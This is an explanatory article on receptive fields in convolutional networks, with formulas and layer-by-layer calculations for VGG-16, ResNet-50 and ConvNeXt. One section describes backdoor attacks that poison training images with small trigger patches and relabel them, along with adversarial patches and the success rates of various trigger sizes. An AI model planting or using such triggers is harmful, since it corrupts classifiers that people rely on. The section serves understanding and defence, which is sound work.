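# Receptive fields in convolutional networks and the size of the patterns they can detect

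## Convolutional layers, receptive fields and what it means to detect a pattern

A convolutional neural network processes data on a grid by applying small sets of learned weights at every position. Its output is most often a label for an image. Convolutional networks recognized handwritten characters as early as the 1990s and became the standard tool of computer vision after one won the ImageNet image-classification contest in 2012, though transformers, a newer design, have since taken over some of that work. Each number computed inside the network depends on a limited patch of the image, called its receptive field. The number can represent patterns up to the width of that patch, including smaller ones, but people often assume that a wide receptive field means a large pattern.

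### From pixels to a class label

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one per pixel, for example from 0 for black to 1 for white. A convolutional layer slides a kernel, a small grid of weights that is often 3×3, across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies each weight by the pixel it overlaps and adds the products to get one output number (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*). Most networks then add a learned constant (the bias) and replace negative results with zero.

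Suppose the kernel has −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. Over a plain grey patch, the products cancel and the sum is 0. Over a patch that is black on the left and white on the right, the sum is 3. Rotating that patch by 90 degrees brings the sum back to 0, because the left and right ends of each row then have the same brightness. So this kernel detects vertical edges with the dark side on the left. The network learns its kernels during training, so nobody has to design them by hand.

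The outputs from all positions form a new grid, the feature map, and each number in it is a unit. A layer usually has many kernels, each with its own feature map. A kernel in the next layer has a separate grid of weights for each incoming map and adds up the results. Colour images work the same way, with three incoming grids for red, green and blue. Reusing the same weights at every position greatly reduces the number needed. A unit connected to every pixel of a 100×100 greyscale image needs 10,000 weights, while a 5×5 kernel needs 25 for the whole image.

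Stride is the number of positions the kernel moves between neighbouring outputs. At stride 2, the feature map has about half as many units along each side. Dumoulin and Visin point out that this gives the same result as moving the kernel one position at a time and discarding every other output.

Padding deals with the borders. A kernel that has to stay inside the image fits into fewer positions than there are pixels, so the maps shrink from layer to layer. In an example from *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), ten layers of 5×5 kernels cut a 240-pixel image down to 200 pixels a side and lose 30% of its area. A border of zeros around each layer's input prevents this. For an input of side $i$, a kernel of side $k$, a border $p$ zeros wide and stride $s$, the output has side

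$$o = \left\lfloor \frac{i + 2p - k}{s} \right\rfloor + 1,$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. A 5×5 input with a 3×3 kernel, one ring of zeros and stride 2 gives a 3×3 map.

Pooling layers also slide a window over their input, but they have no weights to learn. Max pooling outputs the largest number in the window and average pooling outputs the mean, so a 2×2 window with stride 2 turns four units into one. Max pooling makes the network less sensitive to small shifts, because the maximum does not change when a strong response moves by one position within the same window.

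After the last convolutional layer, the network has a stack of small maps, perhaps 7×7 units each for an image 224 pixels wide. Many networks now apply global average pooling, which replaces each map with its mean. Others flatten the maps into one long list of values. One or more final layers then combine these numbers, using learned weights, into a score for each class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

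### The receptive field

With a 3×3 kernel, a unit in the first layer depends on nine pixels. A unit in a second 3×3 layer combines nine of those units, and because their patches overlap, it depends on a 5×5 region of the image. A third layer widens the region to 7×7. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) defines the receptive field as the size of the input region that produces a given feature, and derives a formula for it from the kernel sizes and strides. Only pixels inside the region can affect the unit, and those near the centre usually affect it more.

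Receptive fields become very wide in large networks. By the same calculation, a unit in the last feature maps of VGG-16, a 16-layer network used in many security studies, has a receptive field 212 pixels across. In the deeper ResNet-50, it is 483 pixels across, more than twice the width of the 224-pixel images that both networks normally take.

The term "receptive field" comes from physiology. *Receptive Fields of Visual Neurons* (Spillmann, 2014) traces it to Sherrington, who used it for touch in 1906, and to Hartline, who in 1938 applied it to the small area of a frog's retina where light excites a single optic nerve fibre. Hubel and Wiesel then mapped the fields of cells in the visual cortex in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (1959). One of their cells fired weakly for a 1° spot of light at the centre of its field, and not at all for an 8° spot that covered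 the whole field, because light on the flanks cancelled the effect of light on the centre. A vertical slit of light, 1° by 8°, made the cell fire strongly, but a horizontal slit had no effect.

The two physiologists later proposed that the cortex works as a hierarchy, and *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) presented a computer model based on that idea. The model repeats the same connections at every position, and its receptive fields grow with depth until those of the last layer cover the whole input. Today's convolutional networks descend from this model.

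### Extent, detail size and the two limits

The size of a pattern can mean its extent, which is the side length of the smallest square that contains it, or its detail size, which is the width of its finest feature. For a white 3×3 square, both are 3 pixels. A checkerboard of single black and white pixels across a 224×224 image has an extent of 224 pixels and a detail size of 1. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) uses a measure similar to extent, the "minimum covering box" around a whole pattern. This box doesn't measure how fine the pattern's details are. For example, two white dots in the same row, 20 pixels apart, have an extent of 21 pixels but a detail size of 1.

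The word "detect" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that a unit's output changes when a pattern appears, or that the unit gives an output for that pattern that it gives for no other. A unit that averages a 7×7 patch detects one white pixel on a black background only in the first sense. The pixel raises the unit's output from 0 to 1/49, but the output is the same wherever in the patch the pixel lies, and a very faint grey over the whole patch produces it too.

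Distinguishing one pattern from others requires more specific weights. Suppose a unit has a 5×5 kernel with a weight of 1 in the nine central positions and −1 in the sixteen around them, adds a bias of −8, and sets negative results to zero. In an image where every pixel is either black (0) or white (1), this unit outputs 1 for a white 3×3 square surrounded by black, and 0 for everything else. Even one black pixel in the square or one white pixel in the ring around it reduces the output to zero. The kernel must be five pixels wide, although the square is only three, because it has to cover the black ring. A unit with a 3×3 receptive field would give the same output for the square as for the middle of a white wall.

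The receptive field limits the size of the pattern a unit can detect, because two images that agree on every pixel inside the field produce the same output. In the two-dot example, a unit with a 7-pixel receptive field can have at most one dot in its field. Moving the other dot from 20 pixels away to 30 changes nothing inside the field, so no choice of weights can make the output depend on the spacing. The output of a unit in a later layer can depend on the spacing if its field is wide enough to include both dots. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025), on networks that reconstruct medical images, gives the receptive field of one architecture as 49 pixels at depth 1, 143 at depth 2, 331 at depth 3 and more than 640 at depth 4. The field exceeds the width of the image only at depth 4, which allows pixels at opposite edges to affect the same output.

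Yet the unit with the 7-pixel field can respond to a single pixel, and so can a unit with a field of 700. Widening the field adds pixels that can affect the unit and keeps the ones that already could. A network can still miss small patterns for other reasons. Resizing can discard them before the first layer, strides can skip over them (a sampling error known as aliasing), and pooling can dilute a small response among many others. Araujo and colleagues describe a layer with a kernel size of 1 and a stride of 3, which leaves "holes" between the pixels it reads. In two dimensions such a layer uses one pixel in nine, so it misses eight out of nine single-pixel patterns even though its receptive field is the smallest possible.

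Strides widen the receptive field of every later layer, so stride and receptive field often grow together. This is probably part of why people blame large receptive fields, rather than large strides, when a network misses small things. But the receptive field can also vary while the stride stays the same. Across the twelve networks that Araujo and colleagues list, the receptive field ranges from 195 to 3,039 pixels, while the effective stride (the distance in input pixels between the receptive fields of neighbouring units) is 32 in every one.

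A large receptive field does not by itself impose a minimum pattern size, because a network can learn to give the background very little weight. *YOLO-TS* (2024), which deals with traffic signs, cautions that an excessively large receptive field may take in too much background noise and lead to false or imprecise detections of small objects. That may well be true of many trained detectors, but it depends on how they have learned to use the extra pixels.

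### Backdoors, triggers and adversarial patches

This matters most when someone has chosen the pattern deliberately, as in a backdoor attack. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives a square of white pixels as an example of a trigger, and names BadNets, from 2017, as the first attack to plant a backdoor through the training data. The attackers added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice. The classifier learned to assign any image with the patch to that class.

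An adversarial patch is a confined region of an image whose contents an attacker has optimised to make an ordinary, untampered model err. Brown, Mané and colleagues printed one as a sticker in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but labelled it "toaster" with 99% confidence when the sticker was on the table. A backdoor attacker can teach the model to respond to almost anything, whereas the maker of a patch has to use what the model already responds to. This constraint affects how large the change to the image must be. Changing one pixel is enough to fool a classifier on most 32×32 images if the attacker knows the model, tailors the change to each image and accepts any wrong answer. Brown and colleagues needed a significantly larger patch to force a chosen answer on any image, at any location, from a model they had no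 access to.

Small backdoor triggers are easier to hide. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) lists trigger size among the four most relevant parameters of an attack, with position, colour and the share of training images that the attacker alters. Very small triggers can work. Li and colleagues planted a 3×3 trigger in VGG-19 and ResNet-34 using 32-pixel images, and reached an attack success rate of 100%, meaning that the models put every triggered test image in the attacker's class. VGG-19 is a deeper version of VGG-16, so its last units have receptive fields several times wider than those images, yet it still responded to a three-pixel trigger. When the trigger moved by two or three pixels at test time, success fell below 50%. The receptive fields were wide enough to cover both positions, so their width cannot explain the drop.

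It is less clear how much a larger trigger helps an attacker. *TrojanZoo* (2020) reports that most attacks did about as well with single-pixel triggers as with larger ones. *Explainability Matters* (2021), which tried triggers from 1×1 to 4×4 pixels on medical images, also got high success rates from a single pixel in the best cases, but found that attacks generally improved with size. The effect of size may also depend on the attacker's goal. In *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025), larger triggers were generally better at making a detector mislabel an object, but attacks that made the object disappear from the results always succeeded, whatever the trigger size.

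Unlike attackers, defenders do not know the trigger, so they have to assume something about its size before they can look for it. *DHBE* (2023) contrasts small, intense triggers with faint ones that cover the whole image, such as a sinusoidal wave or changes to the least significant bit of the pixel values. A search for a compact square will miss both of these faint triggers. Against adversarial patches, defenders can also build the network from units with small receptive fields, so that a patch can affect only the few units whose fields overlap it.

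## Calculating the receptive field of a stack of layers

In a plain stack of layers, the width of the receptive field depends only on the kernel sizes and strides, not on the learned weights, so anyone with the list of layers can calculate it before training. With square kernels, the separate calculations for height and width give the same answer, so it is enough to follow a single row of pixels.

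### The recurrence and the closed form

In a stack of $L$ layers, layer 1 is nearest the image. Map 0 is the image, and map $l$ is the output of layer $l$, which has a kernel $k_l$ wide and a stride $s_l$. For a single unit in map $L$, $r_l$ is the width of the region of map $l$ that can affect it. In map $L$ that region is the unit itself, so $r_L = 1$. The width of the receptive field in pixels is $r_0$.

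To get from $r_l$ to $r_{l-1}$, lay out the windows that the $r_l$ units read in the map below. The leftmost window covers $k_l$ positions. Each of the other $r_l - 1$ windows starts $s_l$ positions further right than its neighbour, so it extends the stretch by $s_l$. Therefore

$$r_{l-1} = k_l + (r_l - 1)\,s_l = s_l \cdot r_l + (k_l - s_l).$$

For example, with a kernel of 5 and a stride of 3, two neighbouring units together depend on 5 + 3 = 8 positions. Araujo and colleagues give the recurrence in the form on the right. The recurrence still holds when the stride is larger than the kernel, but the range then includes positions that no window covers.

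They solve it with a telescoping sum, but there is a shorter route. Subtracting 1 from both sides gives

$$r_{l-1} - 1 = s_l\,(r_l - 1) + (k_l - 1).$$

The quantity $r - 1$ starts at 0 in the last map. On the way down to the image, each layer multiplies it by its own stride and then adds its own $k - 1$. So the contribution of layer $l$ passes through the strides of all the layers between it and the image, and the total is

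$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i .$$

For the layer nearest the image, the product is empty and counts as 1. With three layers, the sum is $1 + (k_1 - 1) + (k_2 - 1)s_1 + (k_3 - 1)s_1 s_2$. A layer with a 1×1 kernel adds nothing to the sum. The last layer's stride does not appear because a stride only spreads out the windows of later layers.

The same sum can be computed from the image upwards. The width starts at 1, and each layer adds $k - 1$ times the product of the strides of all earlier layers. This gives the receptive field of every layer in one pass. Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, work through part of a pose-estimation network in both directions and get 400 pixels each time. They call the whole region the "effective receptive field", but other papers use that name only for the part of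 the region with a noticeable influence. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) applies the upward version to Impala, a network for reinforcement learning. Impala's first 3×3 convolution has a field of 3 pixels, a 3×3 pooling layer with stride 2 widens that to 5, and the next two 3×3 convolutions add 4 pixels each, for 9 and then 13.

### Why depth adds and stride multiplies

Two layers in a row act like a single layer with a wider window. *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Long, Shelhamer and Darrell, 2014) gives the rule for combining them. If the lower layer has kernel size $k'$ and stride $s'$, and the upper layer has $k$ and $s$, the pair has kernel size $k' + (k-1)s'$ and stride $s s'$. The strides multiply because one step in the upper layer is $s$ steps in the lower one, each $s'$ pixels long. The kernel size grows by $(k-1)s'$ because the upper kernel's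 first position covers $k'$ pixels and each of the other $k-1$ positions extends the window by $s'$ pixels.

Ten 3×3 layers with stride 1 have a receptive field of 21 pixels. If each has stride 2 instead, the field is 2,047 pixels, although a 224-pixel image would shrink to a single unit after eight layers. A stride-2 layer enlarges the field more when it comes earlier. In a stack of five 3×3 layers where only one has stride 2, the field is 19 pixels if that layer comes first and 11 if it comes last.

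For three 3×3 layers with stride 1, the formula gives 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 pixels, which matches the earlier count and is the same as for a single 7×7 layer. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) used this to justify building the VGG networks almost entirely from 3×3 kernels. If every layer has $C$ input and $C$ output feature maps, the three small layers need $27C^2$ weights and the large one needs $49C^2$. The network also sets negative values to zero after each of the three small layers, instead of only once after the large one.

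### VGG-16, layer by layer

VGG-16 has thirteen 3×3 convolutions with stride 1, in five groups, and a 2×2 pooling layer with stride 2 after each group. Each convolution widens the receptive field by twice the product of the strides of all earlier layers, and each pooling layer widens it by that product.

| Layers | Product of earlier strides | Pixels added per layer | Receptive field after each layer |
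|---|---|---|---|
| Two convolutions | 1 | 2 | 3, 5 |
| Pooling | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Two convolutions | 2 | 4 | 10, 14 |
| Pooling | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Three convolutions | 4 | 8 | 24, 32, 40 |
| Pooling | 4 | 4 | 44 |
| Three convolutions | 8 | 16 | 60, 76, 92 |
| Pooling | 8 | 8 | 100 |
| Three convolutions | 16 | 32 | 132, 164, 196 |
| Pooling | 16 | 16 | 212 |

The last three convolutions account for 96 of the 212 pixels, while the first two account for 4, although all five have kernels of the same size.

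Araujo and colleagues list the same value, 212 pixels, and it is also consistent with a result from Long and colleagues. They turned VGG-16's first fully connected layer into a convolution with a 7×7 kernel and reported a receptive field of 404 pixels. The five pooling layers before it bring the stride to 32, so the kernel adds 6 × 32 = 192 pixels, and 212 + 192 = 404.

### Where each unit's region lies

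The effective stride of the whole stack is the product of all its strides, and there is a matching quantity for padding. If layer $l$ adds $p_l$ zeros on the left, then

$$S = \prod_{i=1}^{L} s_i, \qquad P = \sum_{l=1}^{L} p_l \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i .$$

If we number the units in a row of the last map and the pixels in a row of the input from 0, the receptive field of unit $u$ starts at pixel $-P + uS$ and ends $r_0 - 1$ pixels further right. Its centre is at $-P + uS + (r_0 - 1)/2$, so the receptive fields of neighbouring units have centres $S$ pixels apart. If each layer has a kernel of odd width $k$ and pads by $(k-1)/2$, the centres fall on pixels 0, $S$, $2S$ and so on.

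Padding does not appear in the formula for the size of the field, but it shifts the regions and fills part of those near the borders with zeros. In VGG-16, $S$ is 32 and $P$ is 90, so the region of the first unit in a row runs from pixel −90 to pixel 121. Only 122 of those 212 positions are in the image. A 224×224 image gives a final map of 7×7 units. Only the middle unit, whose region runs from pixel 6 to pixel 217 in both directions, has a field with no padding. A corner unit depends on about 30% of the image.

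This changes when the network runs on a larger image. Simonyan and Zisserman note that when they apply VGG to a whole photograph rather than a crop, real pixels from around the crop replace the zeros, and the units take in more context. In some software, the positions also depend on the image size. According to the documentation for *compute receptive field from graph def*, the calculator that Araujo and colleagues released, TensorFlow's "SAME" setting chooses the amount of padding from the input resolution, so some results can be unknown until the user supplies it.

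### ResNet-50 has two different answers

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He et al., 2015) introduced ResNet-50, which is built from blocks of three convolutions (1×1, 3×3 and 1×1) with a skip connection that adds the block's input to its output. Only the 3×3 convolution in each block widens the receptive field. The network starts with a 7×7 convolution and a 3×3 pooling layer, both with stride 2, followed by four stages of 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks. The first block in each of the last three stages halves the height and width of the feature map again.

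The table in their paper names the blocks that do this halving, but not the layer inside the block. According to the documentation of PyTorch's *resnet50*, the original network has the stride of 2 on the first 1×1 convolution, while PyTorch's version has it on the 3×3. The receptive field differs between the two:

| After | Stride on the 1×1 | Stride on the 3×3 |
|---|---|---|
| 7×7 convolution | 7 | 7 |
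| 3×3 pooling | 11 | 11 |
| Stage 1 (3 blocks) | 35 | 35 |
| Stage 2 (4 blocks) | 99 | 91 |
| Stage 3 (6 blocks) | 291 | 267 |
| Stage 4 (3 blocks) | 483 | 427 |

In stage 2, the effective stride goes from 4 to 8. If the 1×1 convolution halves the resolution, all four 3×3 kernels are applied to units 8 pixels apart. Each adds 16 pixels, so the stage adds 64 and the receptive field grows from 35 to 99 pixels. If the first 3×3 convolution halves the resolution instead, its inputs are still 4 pixels apart and it adds only 8 pixels, so the stage adds 56 instead of 64. The next two stages likewise add 16 and 32 fewer pixels, and the total reduction of 8 + 16 + 32 = 56 pixels is the difference between 483 and 427.

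The figure of 483 matches the one Araujo and colleagues published, but they measured yet another arrangement. According to comments in the source code of their model library, which Code Climate reproduces, the library halves the map at the end of the previous stage to save memory, and the results are identical to those of the original. The receptive field is also identical, since every 3×3 kernel still reads units with the same spacing. The calculation also gives the published values for the deeper versions. ResNet-101 has 23 blocks in stage 3 instead of 6, which adds 17 × 32 pixels for a total of 1,027. ResNet-152 has 8 blocks in stage 2 and 36 in stage 3, which gives 1,507.

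A receptive field given for "ResNet-50" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies the version. The 3×3 arrangement dates back at least to *Aggregated Residual Transformations for Deep Neural Networks* (2016), and PyTorch calls it ResNet V1.5. The difference matters slightly even for ordinary 224-pixel images. With padding of $(k-1)/2$ throughout, a 483-pixel field covers the whole image for every final unit. With a 427-pixel field, the units in the top row and the left column miss a 10-pixel strip at the opposite edge.

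### Branches, dilation and upsampling

A skip connection creates a second path from the image to the same unit, and the formula gives one value per path. Araujo and colleagues show that the largest value is the network's receptive field size, provided the paths are aligned. Paths are aligned when they have the same effective stride and their regions have the same centre.

When parallel branches have different overall strides, the size of the receptive field can vary from one output unit to the next. In one example, the first branch is a single layer with a kernel of 5, a stride of 2 and two zeros of padding on the left. The second branch is two layers with kernels of 3, a stride of 1 and no padding, and a final layer adds the two outputs. For the second output unit, the branches cover pixels 0–4 and 1–5, so the receptive field is six pixels wide. For the third, both cover pixels 2–6, so it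 is five pixels wide. Beyond that unit, the two regions move further apart and the receptive field grows.

In ResNet-50 the paths are aligned, but their receptive fields have very different widths. Richter, Schöning and colleagues (2021), in *Should You Go Deeper?*, calculate the smallest receptive field as well as the largest. The skip connections let information bypass every 3×3 convolution, so the smallest field of a final unit is the 11 pixels from the first two layers. The largest is 483 pixels, and the unit combines information from fields of many widths in this range.

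Dilation puts gaps between the weights of a kernel. A kernel of width $k$ with dilation $\alpha$ spans $\alpha(k-1) + 1$ positions, and that number replaces $k$ in the formula. A 3×3 kernel with dilation 2 spans 5 positions in each direction but still has nine weights. Three 3×3 layers with dilations of 1, 2 and 4 have a receptive field of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 pixels in each direction, compared with 7 without dilation.

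Dilation can also preserve the size of receptive fields when a stride is removed. Removing a stride of 2 alone gives later layers finer detail but smaller fields. Long and colleagues describe how to keep the fields the same size by putting zeros between the weights of the kernels that follow. The output grid is still denser than it was with the stride.

Many recent networks use separable convolutions, which split a convolution into a depthwise step that filters each feature map separately and a 1×1 step that mixes the maps. Together, the two steps have the same receptive field as an ordinary convolution of the same kernel width, so the calculation doesn't change.

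For this calculation, the kernel size $k$ of an upsampling layer, which enlarges a map, is the number of input units along one side that contribute to one output. Bilinear interpolation computes each output from the nearest four inputs, two in each direction, so $k$ is 2. Long and colleagues treat upsampling by a factor $f$ as a stride of $1/f$. Doubling a map whose units are 32 pixels apart with bilinear interpolation therefore adds 32 pixels to the receptive field and leaves the new units 16 pixels apart. A 3×3 convolution after that adds another 32 pixels.

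### Operations that take in the whole image

Some operations connect a unit to every pixel in one step. A fully connected layer is a convolution whose kernel covers its entire input. In VGG-16, such a layer has a 404-pixel receptive field that runs from pixel −90 to pixel 313, well past both edges of a 224-pixel image. Global average pooling before the classifier also connects the class scores to every pixel, although each unit being averaged keeps its own limited field.

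Attention, the central operation of transformers, replaces the value at each position with a weighted sum over other positions, with weights calculated from the content. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) points out that this gives every layer a global receptive field. Some vision transformers, such as Swin, restrict attention to windows of 7×7 positions or more, so their receptive field grows from layer to layer, much as in a convolutional network.

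Convolutional networks can also feed a global average back into their middle layers. Squeeze-and-excitation modules average each feature map over the whole image, calculate one weight per map from those averages, and multiply the maps by the weights. Every later unit then technically depends on every pixel, but the weights carry no information about where anything is in the image. Richter and colleagues added such modules to ResNet-18 and tested how well a simple classifier could label images from each layer's output. Accuracy rose through the layers in much the same way with and without the modules, which is a good reason to ignore them when calculating the receptive field.

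Batch normalisation affects the receptive field only during training. It rescales each feature map using the mean and variance of the whole map, so each output depends on the whole image. After training, it uses fixed numbers instead.

### Published values, and a more recent network

Araujo and colleagues calculated these receptive fields for the best-known networks of the 2010s. The years are those in their table.

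| Network | Year | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet v2 | 2014 | 195 |
| VGG-16 | 2014 | 212 |
| MobileNet v1 (two sizes) | 2017 | 315 |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 483 |
| Inception v2 | 2015 | 699 |
| ResNet-101 | 2015 | 1,027 |
| Inception v3 | 2015 | 1,311 |
| ResNet-152 | 2015 | 1,507 |
| ResNet-200 | 2015 | 1,763 |
| Inception v4 | 2016 | 2,071 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 2016 | 3,039 |

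The rise came mostly from added layers rather than from larger strides.

ConvNeXt (Liu et al., 2022) is a convolutional network that borrows many design choices from transformers. Each block contains one 7×7 depthwise convolution, which is the only step in the block that combines different positions (*Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, 2025). *Slimmable ConvNeXt* (Haberer, Wilhelm and Landsiedel, 2026) adapts the network so that a weaker device can run it with only some of its feature maps, which leaves the receptive field unchanged.

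The smallest version, ConvNeXt-T, begins with a 4×4 convolution with stride 4, so the receptive field starts at 4 pixels. Its four stages have 3, 3, 9 and 3 blocks, and a 2×2 convolution with stride 2 between stages halves the height and width of the feature map.

- In stage 1, each block adds 6 × 4 = 24 pixels. Three blocks bring the field to 76, and the 2×2 convolution to 80.
- In stage 2, each block adds 48 pixels, which makes 224, and then 232 after the 2×2 convolution.
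- In stage 3, nine blocks add 96 pixels each, which makes 1,096, and then 1,112.
- In stage 4, three blocks add 192 pixels each, and the final receptive field is 1,688 pixels.

The larger versions have 27 blocks in stage 3, 18 more than the smallest version, which brings their receptive field to 3,416 pixels. Even in the smallest version, the receptive field is as wide as a standard 224-pixel image after six of the 18 blocks.

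### Receptive field and accuracy

Araujo and colleagues plotted the ImageNet accuracy of the networks in their table against receptive field size and found a logarithmic relation. On such a curve, going from 200 to 400 pixels improves accuracy about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. They suggest that large receptive fields are necessary for high-level recognition, but with diminishing returns. One of their examples is MobileNet, which has a larger receptive field than VGG-16 and is almost as accurate with 1/27 of the computation.

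They also warn that the plot does not show causation, because depth, the number of feature maps, skip connections and batch normalisation all changed over the same years, and each affects accuracy. They conjecture that a large receptive field is necessary and propose to test this by varying kernel sizes and strides within one architecture. Depth is the hardest of these factors to separate from receptive field size, since every added 3×3 layer increases both.

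Two comparisons in the VGG paper come close to such a test. Configuration C is VGG-16 with three of its 3×3 convolutions changed to 1×1. As 3×3 layers, those three would have added 8, 16 and 32 pixels by the table above, so the receptive field of C is 156 pixels instead of 212. C was less accurate, which Simonyan and Zisserman took as evidence that spatial context matters, though C also has about 4 million fewer weights. In the other comparison, they replaced each pair of 3×3 layers in a smaller network with one 5×5 layer. The receptive field stayed the same but the error rate was 7% higher, so something other than the receptive field must explain the increase.

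Once the field is wider than the image, the relation between field size and accuracy seems to weaken or disappear. Liu and colleagues tried several kernel sizes while designing ConvNeXt. Accuracy rose from 79.9% with 3×3 kernels to 80.6% with 7×7, and 9×9 and 11×11 kernels brought no further benefit. In the finished layout of ConvNeXt-T, 3×3 kernels would already give a field of 584 pixels, enough for every final unit to cover a whole 224-pixel image. The gain up to 7×7 therefore can't come from new pixels entering those units' fields. It may have more to do with how much distant pixels count, because influence inside the field falls off from the centre in a roughly Gaussian curve, according to *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017). In NVIDIA's *ResNet50 v1.5 for PyTorch*, the ResNet-50 version with the narrower field, 427 pixels, is about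 0.5% more accurate.

Richter and colleagues argue that too large a field wastes layers. They trained VGG networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 images, and again measured how accurately a simple classifier could label images from each layer's output. Accuracy stopped improving at the first layer whose input already had a receptive field wider than the image. In VGG-16 that is the eighth convolution, as expected from the table above, because the seventh convolution's input has a field of exactly 32 pixels and the eighth's has a field of 44. When they replaced the useless layers with global average pooling and a classifier, accuracy improved in every network they tried.

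In one experiment, removing the first two downsampling layers from ResNet-34 made its receptive fields about four times smaller and raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.76% to 92.21%. But it also made the feature maps four times as wide, so the experiment doesn't show whether the smaller receptive fields or the higher-resolution feature maps caused the improvement.

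## How much each pixel inside the receptive field counts

Some pixels in a unit's receptive field affect the unit far more than others. In a deep stack of small kernels, a pixel near the centre can affect the unit along millions of paths, while a pixel in the corner can affect it along only one. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wenjie Luo and colleagues define the effective receptive field as the region whose pixels have a non-negligible influence on the unit, and show that, as a result, it is often much smaller than the full field.

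### Counting paths

One measure of a pixel's influence on a unit is the gradient, the partial derivative of the unit's output with respect to the pixel's value. If the gradient is 0.2, brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.002. Backpropagation, the procedure used to compute gradients in training, finds the gradients for all pixels in one pass. It starts with a 1 at the chosen unit and a 0 at every other unit in the map, and works back to the image.

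In the simplest case, each layer has one feature map, a stride of 1, weights that all equal 1, and no ReLU. The gradient of a unit with respect to a pixel is then the number of paths from that pixel to the unit. Along a single row, one layer with a kernel of width 3 gives the counts 1, 1, 1. Two layers give 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, and three give 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1. In two dimensions, the row and column counts multiply, so with three layers the central pixel has 7 × 7 = 49 paths and a corner pixel has one.

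For kernels of width 2, these counts are the binomial coefficients. Wider kernels give a generalised version of them. Dividing the counts by their total, $k^n$ for $n$ layers of width $k$, turns them into probabilities. Each one is the chance that a walk of $n$ random steps ends at that pixel, if every step is equally likely to land on any of the $k$ positions in the kernel. One step has a variance of $(k^2-1)/12$, and the variances of independent steps add up, so the standard deviation is

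$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}.$$

By the central limit theorem, the distribution approaches a Gaussian as the number of layers grows.

Twenty 3×3 layers have a receptive field 41 pixels wide, but the standard deviation of influence within it is only $\sqrt{20 \times 8/12}$, or about 3.7 pixels. The central 15×15 square has about 92% of the total influence on 13% of the area. Along one row, the central pixel has 377,379,369 paths to the output, while the pixel at either end has one. With eighty layers, the field is 161 pixels wide and the standard deviation is 7.3 pixels. Quadrupling the depth makes the field about four times as wide but only doubles the spread of influence, so the effective part becomes a smaller share of the field as the network gets deeper.

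### When the proof holds

Real kernels have unequal weights. The proof still holds if the weights are positive and the same in every layer, because they then act as the probabilities of the steps. Networks usually start training with random weights that average zero. The expected gradient is then zero everywhere, but its variance has the same Gaussian shape. The typical size of the gradient is the square root of this variance, a Gaussian $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide, or 5.2 pixels for the twenty layers.

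The Gaussian result requires further assumptions when the network uses ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The values entering ReLU must be symmetric around zero, and which units are active must not depend on the weights or the gradients from later layers. Training breaks these assumptions. The Gaussian also describes only the overall shape, so individual pixels can deviate from it.

The architecture doesn't force influence to concentrate at the centre. Suppose each of the twenty kernels has a 1 in the middle of its right column and 0 everywhere else. Each layer then shifts the image by one pixel, so the final unit depends only on the pixel 20 positions to its right, at the edge of its field, with a gradient of 1. This is extremely unlikely with equal or random weights, but training could in principle produce it.

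Luo and colleagues checked the theory on untrained stacks of 3×3 layers with random inputs. The gradients looked perfectly Gaussian without ReLUs and nearly Gaussian with them. On logarithmic axes, the width of the effective field grew with depth with a slope of 0.56, compared with the predicted 0.5. Its ratio to the full field had a slope of −0.43, compared with the predicted −0.5.

### Strides, dilation and skip connections

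A stride widens the effective receptive field as well as the full one. In *Supplementary Material for Understanding the Effective Receptive Field*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) treat every layer after a stride as a dilated layer at full resolution. The length of each layer's steps in the random walk is multiplied by the product of the strides before it, so the variance that the layer adds is multiplied by the square of that product.

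If all weights are equal and each pooling layer counts as an average, this calculation gives VGG-16 a standard deviation of about 28 pixels. A band of two standard deviations on each side is 110 pixels wide, about half of the 212-pixel field. The last three convolutions and the final pooling layer account for three quarters of the variance. The calculation is only a rough guide to the trained network, and Luo and colleagues caution that networks with strides need many more layers before the Gaussian shape is clear. Measurements do support the effect of stride. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) reports that ResNet-50's effective field, averaged over 5,000 photographs, grew from stage to stage by roughly the ratio of the strides.

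Dilation also made the effective receptive field much larger when Luo and colleagues gave three layers of a 15-layer network dilations of 2, 4 and 8. The field's shape was then closer to a rectangle than to a round Gaussian.

Skip connections make the effective receptive field smaller. A signal can pass through each residual block by its convolutions or by the skip connection, so a network of $D$ blocks has $2^D$ routes. Most routes use the convolutions of about half the blocks. Since the width of the effective field grows with the square root of the number of layers, the field for these routes is about $1/\sqrt{2}$ (71%) of the width for the route through every convolution.

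### What training changes

Luo and colleagues also measured two residual networks before and after training. The first classified the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10 and had a receptive field of 74 pixels. Its effective field grew during training but did not fill the image, yet the network reached 89% accuracy. The second labelled every pixel of street scenes and had a receptive field of 505 pixels. Its effective field grew from about 100 pixels in diameter to about 150, and then covered about 7% of the receptive field's area.

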